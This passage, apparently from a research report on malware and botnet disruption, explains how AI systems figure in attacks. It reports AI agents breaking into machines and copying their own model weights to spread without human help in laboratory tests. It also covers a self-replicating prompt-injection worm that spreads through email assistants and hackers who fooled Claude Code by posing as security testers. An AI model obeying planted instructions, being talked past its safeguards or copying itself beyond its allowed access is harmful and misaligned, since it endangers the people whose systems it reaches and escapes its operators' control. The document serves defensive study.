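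For the main test, the researchers built mailboxes from the emails of 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Each mailbox held 100 real emails and one infected email. In 3,000 trials, an assistant running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered emails, expanded drafts, or wrote new emails from a subject line. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails at a time, about one in five of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the worm and private details. The rate was lower for emails written from a subject line, because the assistant retrieved the infected email less often.

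If a user sends ten such emails a day, all to people with the same kind of assistant, and one in five causes a new infection, each infected assistant would infect two more a day. The number of infected assistants would triple daily. If only one recipient in ten had such an assistant, the number would grow by 20% a day and double in about four days. Even that rate is probably too high, since people often write to the same few contacts. The laboratory mailboxes were also so small that 20 emails made up a fifth of each one. In a mailbox with thousands of emails, the infected one would be much less likely to make the top 20.

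The researchers passed the text along chains of 20 assistants, including it in the model's input each time. More than 90% of attempts reproduced the worm and its harmful output up to the eleventh assistant, but only 40% to 80% did by the twentieth, depending on how many other emails the model received. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) found that the attack also worked on Falcon3, a model released in December 2024. These are all laboratory results, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that they show the attack is feasible but do not document a worm on public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) later reported a self-copying attack that passed through several AI agents in a production-scale system.

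Cohen and colleagues also built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, which measures how much of a draft repeats the emails that the model received. A Morris II draft repeats more than ordinary drafts, which repeat little, because it has to contain the worm's text. In tests the detector caught every infected draft and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean ones. It doesn't need a sample of the worm in advance, unlike the content filters that Moore and colleagues studied after Code Red.

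Infected drafts would normally be rare, so even with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, most of the detector's warnings would be false. Suppose a company's assistants write 10,000 drafts a day and ten of them carry the worm. The detector would flag those ten and about 150 clean ones, so people might soon start ignoring its warnings. It was also less accurate on unfamiliar mail. On a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.96 to 1.0 against new wordings of the attack, but 0.79 to 0.97 on a collection of Hillary Clinton's emails. The researchers did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it, for instance with a worm that rephrases itself in every copy.

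A company that hosts such assistants could run a detector on every draft, which would cover all its customers at once. It could probably also trace the worm, since each copy travels in an email with a sender, a recipient and a time.

### Programs that query a model while they run

In July 2025, Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, found malware that used a hosted model in a real attack. According to The Hacker News (2025), the team received reports on 10 July of suspicious emails impersonating ministry officials. The attached program, LameHug, queried Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. It sent the model fixed requests for Windows commands, then ran the commands it received. These gathered information about the computer and copied the user's documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group's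 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, describes it as the first malware Google had observed querying a language model in live operations.

Hugging Face was in a good position to investigate because the provider of a hosted model normally receives the text of each request, an access token and the internet address the request came from. LameHug sent its requests from victims' computers, so those addresses would point to infected machines, much like the log of a sinkhole. Victims' employers could also look for this traffic, because Splunk's *Analytics Story* notes that calls to this service are abnormal in most company networks. However, such traffic can be misleading. The security company Akamai examined a program whose requests looked like calls to an AI model but went to a command channel.

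The tokens would probably not have led to the attackers, because Google thinks they were stolen. TAO Daily's *Black Hat 2025*, citing research by the security company Cato, puts their number at about 270. Revoking one would have achieved little, so Hugging Face would have had to revoke them all or block the program's fixed requests. Either step would have left LameHug without commands to run on a new victim's computer. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, stolen documents went to separate servers that the attackers controlled, so these steps would not have recovered them. The attackers could also have written the commands into the program, as is usual in ordinary malware.

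CERT-UA attributed LameHug with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian government hacking group. It did not give its reasons, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025).

Google investigated PROMPTFLUX and also provided the AI model that the program was designed to use. Its analysts found the program in early June 2025. It contained a key for Google's Gemini model, which the developer intended to use to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. But the program was unfinished. The developer had disabled the function that would update it, and Google judged that it could not yet compromise a victim's device or network.

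Anyone with a sample of PROMPTFLUX could read the key, and Google could look up the account that had issued it. Google says it disabled the "assets" connected with the program but does not list them. Without a working key, PROMPTFLUX could no longer get new code, so antivirus makers could update their software to recognise it. It would still be on the computer, though, and could presumably keep trying to copy itself to USB drives and shared folders, since that does not require a model.

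A provider can also learn about attackers from the help they request. An Iranian state-sponsored group asked Gemini to help with a script that contained an encryption key and the address of the group's command server. Google used this information to disrupt the group's campaign.

The third program turned out to be a research prototype. The security company ESET (2025) announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware after finding samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. Researchers at New York University then contacted ESET because the samples closely resembled their own work. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), describes a program that carries written instructions in place of finished malicious code. On each computer, a model turns the instructions into code that finds valuable files and then copies, encrypts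 or destroys them.

They tested it with two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b, on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. The models identified 63% and 69% of the sensitive files the researchers had planted. The larger model often refused to extract the files' contents, and on the company server it extracted them in only one run out of ten.

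Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because a provider of hosted models would have revoked their keys or suspended their account. In the university's tests, the model ran on a separate server that the malware contacted over a network, although ESET described it as running locally. Even the smaller model took up about 14 gigabytes. If criminals used the same setup, police could seize the server or a hosting company could disconnect it, as with any other command server. The prototype could not spread to other computers.

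### Searching for keys inside malware

A program that calls a hosted model often has to contain an API key, and researchers can search for these keys because they usually have a recognisable format that shows which provider issued them. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes a search of a year's uploads to VirusTotal that found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake. Combined with a search for prompts, the method also uncovered MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate ransomware on demand. *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

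Fishbein, in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, tested 647 keys found this way in 2026, and only three (about 0.5%) still worked. Fishbein suspects that providers search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them automatically. Age could also explain much of the result, because many of the files were old and their keys may have expired. The three working keys came from recent uploads, which fits either explanation. Most of the 647 keys came from Android apps, so the result is weak evidence of how long a key in new malware keeps working before anyone uploads a sample.

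### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

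The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate individually. These deceptions worked long enough to get the campaign started. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but does not describe the warning in more detail. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them.

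Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage from the requests, and "tactical" work presumably excludes building the software that directed Claude. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results.

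Anthropic took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The bans did not remove the access the hackers had already gained to their victims' networks. Claude had collected passwords there and, in one example, created a hidden user account for later access. Anthropic also found evidence that the hackers had passed their access on to other teams. Only the victims could end that access, by changing passwords and removing accounts.

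Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, but publishes hardly any evidence. It describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the targets would interest an intelligence service, but this description could fit groups working for several governments. An AI provider may hold much better evidence in its account records, such as payment details and login addresses, but outsiders can't assess it unless the provider publishes it. Mandiant's report on APT1 at least gave the reasons for its attribution, so readers could look for weaknesses in them.

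Security researchers also criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations could search for in their logs. ESET had published the fingerprints of seven PromptLock samples. Fingerprints might have been less useful in this case, because the hackers relied mostly on freely available security tools that legitimate testers also use. But Anthropic could see only what the hackers did through Claude, so publishing their server addresses could have helped victims it had not identified.

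### Shai-Hulud in the npm registry

Software registries offer a similar point of control. GitHub runs npm, the main registry for packages of JavaScript code, which developers download and build into their own programs. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm.

When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for access tokens and keys, which let software log in to a service without a person typing a password. According to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the worm sent these credentials to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm as the developer and published infected versions of other packages, which could infect anyone who installed them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at Palo Alto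 Networks believed the attacker had used a language model to write the script, but the worm did not need one to spread.

Published counts differ, probably in part because some sources count packages and others count versions. Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, including several from CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA reported more than 500 packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions.

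GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September and traced it to one maintainer's compromised account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after 'Shai-Hulud' supply chain compromise*. A registry records which account published each version and when, so finding this account was far easier than finding the first infected machine in 1988. But the account belonged to a victim, so finding it did not identify the attacker.

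GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that showed known signs of the worm. It could filter every upload on its own because all new npm versions pass through its servers, whereas filtering out Code Red would have required nearly every network to cooperate.

Removing a package from npm did not delete it from computers that had already installed it, or from the package caches that many companies keep. CISA told companies to search those caches and return to versions published before 16 September. It also urged developers to replace all their credentials immediately, because a stolen npm token could be used to publish more infected packages until someone revoked it. GitHub announced stricter rules for publishing, including two-factor login and tokens that expire after seven days.

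### The second wave

Shai-Hulud returned in November, while some of these changes had yet to take effect. The attack came shortly before 9 December, when npm was due to revoke an older type of token, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC, reported almost 500 infected packages in *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025). Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) later counted 796, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. That figure shows how widely developers used the packages, and most of the downloads may not have been infected versions.

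The new version ran before a package had finished installing, which gave it more victims. Unit 42 (2025), the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found more than 25,000 malicious repositories under about 350 users' accounts. GitHub deleted them, but about 1,000 new ones were appearing every half hour, according to figures from the security company Wiz reported by Particle.news. Unit 42 also found a fallback function that could try to destroy the user's home directory, which holds their personal files. This makes revoking a token riskier, because the loss of access might trigger the function on a computer where the worm is still running.

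Revoking the stolen credentials also required several companies to act. Check Point's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports that a review of about 20,000 repositories verified 775 exposed GitHub tokens and 788 credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. GitHub could revoke its own tokens, but the cloud companies and their customers had to revoke the others. Revocation was slow even on npm. Particle.news' *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Exposes 400,000 Developer Secrets Across NPM and GitHub* reports Wiz's finding that more than 60% of the exposed npm tokens still worked on 1 December, a week after the outbreak became public.

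Automatic removal would be faster, but it would block legitimate software. GitHub wrote in 2026 that developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. Its software scans every version, but a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts, because a false alarm rate of 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate packages a day. The Virtual Donkey's rate of 1.5% would disrupt about 450 packages a day.

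### Stolen accounts, other providers and local models

Closing an account is less effective when the account belongs to a victim of the malware. Google found that the program QUIETVAULT stole GitHub and npm tokens, then used AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. If such a tool calls a hosted model, the requests reach the provider from a genuine customer's account, and closing it also cuts off that customer.

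Attackers can also replace a banned account. Fishbein reports that some buy access through intermediaries that accept cryptocurrency without checking identities, so the model provider's payment records identify only the intermediary. Attackers may instead switch providers. Raz and colleagues designed their prototype to work with many model services, and a ban by one would not affect its access to the others. Providers can share what they know, as Anthropic says it did with industry partners, but each sees only the requests that reach its own models.

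Some attackers use models on servers that other people have left open to the internet. Fishbein cites a survey that found more than 175,000 such servers running one popular program for open-weight models. These servers often require no login, so there is no account to revoke. Instead, somebody has to find the server's owner and persuade them to secure it, which is about as slow as getting an infected router cleaned. Guan and colleagues ran their laboratory worm on a locally hosted model, so no outside provider had a log of its requests.

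## Taking down networks built without a centre, 2026

GitHub could block Shai-Hulud because every npm package passes through its servers. Police can similarly block malware that depends on servers they can reach. Between 15 and 19 June 2026, authorities in Europe and North America disabled 326 servers and 142 domain names, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026). This disrupted three malicious programs that criminals offered to each other as a service.

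Three other operations that year targeted botnets that could survive the loss of a server. Sality had no central server. Glassworm used ordinary rented servers, but infected computers had several ways to find the address of a new one. Kimwolf, one of four botnets that police acted against in March, had already recovered once from losing its control servers, because it could take over millions of devices in a few days.

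### Kimwolf's route into home networks

The Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024 and infected devices such as routers and cameras. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), criminals used it in October 2025 to start Kimwolf, a variant that spread in a new way. Most botnets of this kind search the internet for poorly protected devices, but they miss devices hidden behind home routers. Kimwolf reached those devices through residential proxy networks, which sell access to other people's home internet connections.

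Several of these networks did not stop customers from connecting to other devices in the same home. Many cheap Android TV boxes also accepted commands from any device on the home network without a password. In January, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) gave the example of a house guest whose phone contains a hidden proxy program. By the time the guest leaves, the host's TV box and digital photo frame may be part of the botnet. Offices were also exposed, and the security company Infoblox said that nearly a quarter of its customers had at least one device in a proxy service that Kimwolf targeted.

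Benjamin Brundage, a student who founded the security company Synthient, tracked the botnet through the autumn. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* put its size at more than 2 million devices. Brundage also watched it recover from an earlier attack on its control servers, growing from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. It added roughly 700 devices a minute, while the FBI had cleaned about 33 computers a day in the PlugX operation.

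Seizing servers would therefore achieve little while the infection route stayed open. On 17 December 2025, Brundage privately warned 11 proxy companies. Nearly all the new infections were coming through one of them, the Chinese network IPIDEA, which blocked the route on 28 December. Synthient published its findings on 2 January 2026. Brundage had delayed publication because only a handful of criminals seemed to know the method, and publishing before the companies could block it would have revealed it to others.

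By March, the disclosure had slowed Kimwolf "somewhat", according to KrebsOnSecurity, while several other botnets were copying its method. The private warning probably slowed Kimwolf more than publication did, since IPIDEA had closed the route five days earlier. Publication put pressure on the other companies and let owners check whether their address was on Synthient's list. It may also have helped the imitators, but they could have learned the method by studying Kimwolf, which had been using it for months.

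### Servers in the United States, suspects in Canada and Germany

On 19 March 2026, investigators seized domain names and virtual servers in the United States that controlled four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the US Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Their operators rented the devices out and used them to flood websites and networks with traffic, at up to about 30 terabits per second. Some of the floods hit the US military's network, so the Pentagon's criminal investigators led the case. Police in Canada and Germany acted against suspected operators at the same time.

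Kimwolf infected some two million devices but accounted for only about 25,000 attack commands, against 200,000 for Aisuru and 90,000 for JackSkid. One explanation, from Zach Edwards of Infoblox in CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, is that a flood often serves to advertise a botnet's size, while the operators earn their money by renting out the devices for fraud or as proxies. A drop in attacks after a takedown is therefore weak evidence that the botnet is gone.

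The authorities named nobody in March, but KrebsOnSecurity had already named a suspect, Jacob Butler of Ottawa, on 28 February. The site's author had a personal stake in the case because he had been a target of the attacks. Canadian police searched Butler's home on the day of the seizures and arrested him on 20 May under a US extradition warrant. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that investigators linked him to Kimwolf through internet addresses, account details, payments and messages obtained through legal orders. In the site's view, he had done little to keep his criminal identity separate from his real one.

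This evidence resembles the account records in the WannaCry case more than anything in the traceback research of 2000 to 2005. Investigators didn't need to find the first infected TV box. Unlike Evgeniy Bogachev in Russia or Park Jin Hyok in North Korea, the suspect was also in a country that cooperates with American courts. CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* described Butler as awaiting extradition on a charge that carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors still had to prove the allegations.

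### What came back after March

Kimwolf's developers had prepared for the loss of their servers. Bada's *Boîtiers Android TV* (August 2026) reported that version 7 of the botnet had been running since February, a month before the seizures. Version 7 kept its list of server addresses on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers copy and no police force can seize. The operators could replace a confiscated server and publish the new address there.

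In June, CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported that, according to a company that protects websites from floods of traffic, eliminating Aisuru and Kimwolf had not improved the situation with such attacks in Russia. The company profits from continued concern about attacks, and other botnets may have launched the recent ones, so this is weak evidence that either botnet recovered.

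Edwards had called the cycle of infection and takedown a merry-go-round, and blamed it on people buying ever more cheap connected devices. Some of those devices come with malicious software already installed. On 2 November, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Google and other companies had dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes infected this way. Cleaning these boxes is of limited use if their manufacturers keep selling infected ones.

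Google also disrupted the proxy network IPIDEA in January and later took action against another, NetNut, with the FBI and the network company Lumen. Google disabled accounts that NetNut had used to control malware and gave technical details to other companies and to police. A botnet like Kimwolf depends on proxy networks to reach new devices, so disrupting those networks does more to reduce its supply of devices than seizing a server does.

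### Glassworm's four routes

Glassworm, like Shai-Hulud, infected software developers' computers. From early 2025, its operators hid it in add-ons for programming tools and in npm and Python packages. They also used passwords stolen from earlier victims to plant it in more than 300 GitHub repositories. The operators gave each infected computer four ways to find their current server.

| Route | What the infected computer found there | Who could close it |
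|---|---|---|
| Solana, a blockchain | Server addresses in notes attached to transactions | Nobody can delete the notes |
| BitTorrent's shared table | Settings filed under keys built into the malware | No single company runs the table |
| Google Calendar | Encoded directions to a server, in the titles of events | Google |
| Rented servers | The malicious programs themselves | The hosting companies |

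BitTorrent lets users exchange files directly between their computers. Each computer stores a small part of a table that helps users find each other, so there is no central copy to seize. The Calendar route had a single owner but was hard to notice, because a computer contacting Google looks normal.

Defenders had to cut all four routes at once because any one of them could restore the others. If Google had deleted the calendar events on Monday and the hosting companies had shut the servers on Tuesday, the operators could have rented a new server on Wednesday and posted its address on Solana. Infected computers would have read it there and downloaded an update containing four new routes. Closing only some of the routes would have achieved very little and warned the operators. Even with an independent 90% chance of closing each route, defenders would close all four only about 66% of the time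 (0.9^4).

CrowdStrike, together with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, acted against the network at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. Every infected computer has since contacted an address that CrowdStrike controls, so companies can find infections by searching their network records for that address. Developers still have to remove the malware and change any passwords it stole.

CrowdStrike has not explained how it dealt with the two routes that nobody owns. Shutting down the servers wouldn't have been enough, since the operators could have posted new addresses. Infected computers now contact CrowdStrike, which suggests that the company found a way to give them its own answer. CrowdStrike has a good reason to keep the method secret, since publishing it might help the operators repair the weakness. But without it, outsiders can't judge how hard the operation would be to undo.

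### Russian comments in the code

CrowdStrike thinks Glassworm's operators are probably based in Russia. The malware checks a computer's language, region and time zone, and quits if they point to a member of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Criminals in the region often avoid local victims. The source code also has Russian comments throughout.

The company warns that neither clue is proof, because anyone can copy the location check and AI tools may have written the Russian comments. Investigators have long treated the language of comments, which programmers write to explain code to each other, as a hint about who wrote the code. A language model can now comment a whole program in fluent Russian for someone who doesn't know the language.

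The location check is somewhat better evidence, because it leaves the operators with fewer victims and makes sense mainly for someone worried about the local police. CrowdStrike also relies on having seen the same pattern for more than a year. But the two clues support each other less than they seem to, since someone who wanted to look Russian would probably fake both. Even if both are genuine, they indicate only a region, not a person or sponsor.

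### The weakness in Sality's list of peers

Sality had no central server. Each infected machine kept a list of super peers, which were infected computers that anyone on the internet could contact directly and that passed along the operator's files. Every 40 minutes, the machine checked whether the peers on its list were still online. It raised the reputation of those that answered and eventually removed those that repeatedly failed to answer.

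A computer infected with Sality accepted any peer that was reachable and answered in the right format. It didn't require a password or check the peer's identity, so defenders could join the network by imitating an infected computer. But Sality did check the operator's digital signature on the programs it received, so defenders couldn't send a program to remove the malware. Rossow and colleagues had found the same limit in every active peer-to-peer botnet by 2012.

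The operator couldn't easily repair this weakness. Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and CrowdStrike argues that a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, leaving two smaller botnets instead of one improved one. Something like this may already have happened, since the same operator ran two separate Sality networks, versions 3 and 4, that couldn't communicate with each other.

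### The operation of 31 August

False entries alone couldn't easily displace Sality's established peers, so CrowdStrike interfered with the 40-minute check to make machines discard them. This was a variation on the methods that had worked against GameOver Zeus and Kelihos. The operation went roughly as follows:

1. The defenders set up sinkholes that behaved like ordinary peers.
2. They started with the super peers, removing the genuine entries from their lists. This broke the connections along which the operator's files travelled.
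3. They put sinkholes in the empty places, which let them follow their progress and record the addresses of infected machines.
4. Firewalls kept them from contacting most of the other machines. They waited for each of these to contact a sinkhole during its regular check, and then emptied its list as well.
5. Meanwhile, they and the police took down the web addresses from which infected machines downloaded new programs. A machine that still held a recent set of the operator's instructions could no longer use it.

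A machine left on all day made 36 checks, so if its list included a sinkhole, it would have made contact within 40 minutes. One that was rarely on could have taken far longer, and CrowdStrike doesn't report how long it took to reach all the machines.

The preparation took much longer than the operation. Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet* (2026), the partners held weekly calls in the final weeks. The Record reported that CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner told Reuters the operation was the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out.

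### 15,000 machines and 11 million addresses

Europol linked 11 million unique internet addresses to the Sality botnet over its lifetime and said it had up to one million infected machines at its peak, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* mistakenly reported the number of addresses as more than 11 million infected devices. CrowdStrike's figure of just over 15,000 covers only the machines that were receiving malicious programs immediately before the operation, as CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* explains.

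Address counts also overstated the size of the Zeus botnet, and Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week for Kimwolf's roughly 2 million devices. A computer that carried Sality for two years and got a new address every month would appear as 24 addresses, so about 460,000 such computers would account for all 11 million addresses. The real number of victims could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how long the average infection lasted and a whole office may share one address.

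If Europol's figure for the peak is right, Sality had lost about 98.5% of its machines before anyone altered its peer lists, presumably because people had replaced old computers and antivirus programs had removed much of the rest. The operation was technically impressive, but it only ended one person's control over what was left of a much larger botnet. David Watson of Shadowserver told Reuters that the remaining machines could still give attackers a foothold inside organisations.

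### What the operation left behind

Isolation may not have stopped the theft. For the past eight years, Sality had mainly installed EggJagger, a program that replaces any cryptocurrency address the user copies with one belonging to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates that this brought in at least $150,000. Once installed, EggJagger needs no further instructions, so it can presumably keep diverting payments to the operator until the computer's owner removes it.

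CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that the botnet could not be recovered. That is plausible for the machines whose peer lists CrowdStrike emptied, since they no longer have any address through which the operator could reach them. It is less clear for computers that Sality later infects from an old USB stick, because the outcome would depend on the peers listed in that copy. The operator could also build a new botnet, as Levashov did repeatedly before his arrest.

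The U.S. Department of Justice did not mention an arrest in its announcement. CrowdStrike places the operator in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, but has not published its reasons. It also describes an attack on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, in which Sality flooded a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the fighting around Kharkiv. The attack is some evidence of the operator's sympathies, but much weaker evidence of the operator's location.

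Most public information about the operation comes from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against malware and advertises a free trial in its account. The Justice Department confirms that the operation took place and who took part, but doesn't say how many machines were isolated. Outsiders can check some of CrowdStrike's claims, because it published the address that infected machines now contact and patterns for finding Sality in a computer's memory. Shadowserver, a non-profit, is handling the notices to victims. There seem to have been no public reports of Sality or Glassworm recovering by early December 2026, though for Sality, a botnet that had lasted 23 years, that covers only three months.

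### What made these networks stoppable

Sality's protocol stayed the same for two decades, so defenders could study the peer check for years, and what they learned about one machine remained true of the others. If machines had accepted only peers with a valid signature, the sinkholes couldn't have joined just by giving the right answers. Defenders would have needed the operator's key or a mistake in how the program checked signatures.

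Glassworm's routes had no common owner, but the malware had to include the locations that infected computers checked, so anyone with a sample could check them too. Posting a server's address on a blockchain protects the address from deletion but also makes it public. Defenders can read each new address as soon as infected machines can, then ask the hosting company to shut the server down. The same applies to Kimwolf's use of Ethereum. Operators can avoid this by giving each machine its own private location to check, but then they have to maintain thousands of them.

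Kimwolf grew mostly through a flaw at one proxy company, which agreed to fix it, and police had a suspect they could arrest. These circumstances had little to do with the botnet's design and would not have helped against Sality, whose operator was probably in Russia and whose malware spread without relying on a proxy company.

All of this took time that defenders may not have against a faster program. Kimwolf had been active for at least five months when police seized its servers, and Glassworm for more than a year. Defenders could also rely on infected machines to keep checking for instructions. A worm that needs no instructions, such as NotPetya in 2017, doesn't have a peer list they can empty or a meeting place they can watch.

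## Worms that carry their own AI model, 2026

A worm that runs an AI model on the machines it captures can choose its next step there, so it may never need to contact an operator or an AI provider. Several research groups tested parts of such a worm between 2024 and 2026. Their results are good evidence that a model can break into poorly protected machines and set up working copies, but weaker evidence that nobody could switch such a worm off, because the researchers measured how it spread and hardly tried to stop it.

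### Copying a model and breaking into a computer

An AI model is mostly one very large file of numbers, called weights, which other software loads and runs. To copy itself, an agent has to get the weights onto another computer, install that software and make the two work together. A worm also has to break into the computer first.

Researchers tested whether AI models could copy themselves before testing whether they could break into other machines. In 2024, Pan, Dai and Fan at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two systems built on open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba could copy themselves without human help. The Fudan group later tested 32 systems, and 11 of them succeeded. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests that covers obtaining resources, stealing a model's weights,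 starting a copy and keeping it running for a long time. They concluded that the five leading models they tested were not yet a credible threat, but could complete many of the individual steps and were improving rapidly. Guan and colleagues point out that neither group tested whether a model could spread by breaking into a varied network of machines.

Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, added hacking to tests of self-replication. An agent had to find a planted flaw in a web application, use it to obtain passwords, and start a working copy of a model on the hacked machine. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) repeats a description of this as the first known demonstration of AI self-replication. That is true only if self-replication is defined to include breaking in, because the Fudan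 systems had copied themselves earlier.

Success depended heavily on the model. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, while the newer and much smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33% on a single graphics processor. Among hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also reached 33% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports about 5% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, so the best result rose about sixteenfold in a year.

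But in those tests Palisade had Claude and the other hosted models install Qwen on the hacked machines, because a hosted model has no access to its own weights and so can't copy itself. Anthropic could close the account behind the first break-in, but the copies would keep running, because Qwen needs no account. Those copies would also be worse attackers than the model that installed them, so they would need more attempts to make each new copy, and every failed attempt is another chance for somebody to notice. An agent needs one or two attempts at a success rate of 81%, about three at 33%, and about 17 at 6%.

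### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and three other institutions, tested a worm on a larger scale, in a network of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers running on shared hardware). Most imitated Linux servers and workstations, and the rest imitated Windows machines and small devices such as a printer and a camera. In each of 15 runs, the researchers started one copy of the worm and left it unattended for seven days. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre graphics processor, and software that divided each attack into stages and kept notes.

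On average, the worm correctly identified the weaknesses of 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The paper gives 23.1 machines as 73.8% of the network, but that is the share of the 31.3 machines; the share of the network's 33 machines is 70%. The longest chains ran to seven generations of copies. Only 44% of individual attacks succeeded. The rest usually failed because the model had written faulty code, rather than because its plan was bad. The worm made up for these failures by trying again, often from a different copy.

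The worm took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. That gives defenders far more time than they had with Slammer, which reached nearly every vulnerable machine on the internet in ten minutes. But it is much less than the six weeks or so that passed before the FBI deleted the Exchange web shells.

The number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady rate at first, whereas most worms speed up as they spread. The test equipment may explain this. To run 15 experiments at once on 30 graphics processors, the team had all the copies send their queries to a shared pool, which could handle about ten queries at a time for each experiment. Each new copy added an attacker but no capacity to run the model. Outside the laboratory, a worm that captured graphics processors would gain capacity as it grew and might accelerate. Guan and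 colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with a single processor could be slower than the Toronto worm. So the five days are not a reliable guide to how long defenders would have.

### Why one patch doesn't stop it

WannaCry needed one Windows flaw. Only one of the 33 machines in the Toronto network had that flaw, so patching it everywhere would have closed that way into only one machine. According to the paper's list of targets, the way into 18 of the machines involved no catalogued software flaw. Somebody had reused a password, left a service open without a login or written an insecure web application. Software makers cannot issue patches for these mistakes, so the owner has to find and correct each one. With each machine weighted equally, the worm succeeded about as often against catalogued flaws (52%) as against the other weaknesses (55%).

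Patches may also arrive too late. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts by using published descriptions of the flaws, which the researchers supplied because the network was sealed off from the internet. A worm at large would have to fetch the descriptions itself, and defenders could watch the source. They would have to act quickly, because real attackers started exploiting one of the three flaws within ten hours of its announcement.

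Copies of the worm also shared any passwords they found, so the worm could infect even a fully patched machine if the owner had used the same password on another one.

Cleaning a machine is less effective as a result, because another copy of the worm can return through the same weakness or look for a second one. If each attempt has a 44% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts will succeed about 90% of the time. But 44% is an average, and the rate varied widely between machines. The worm captured one machine at every attempt, but it captured two others only once each in about 50 attempts. Those two ran web applications, which the model handled badly, so they may become easier to capture as models improve.

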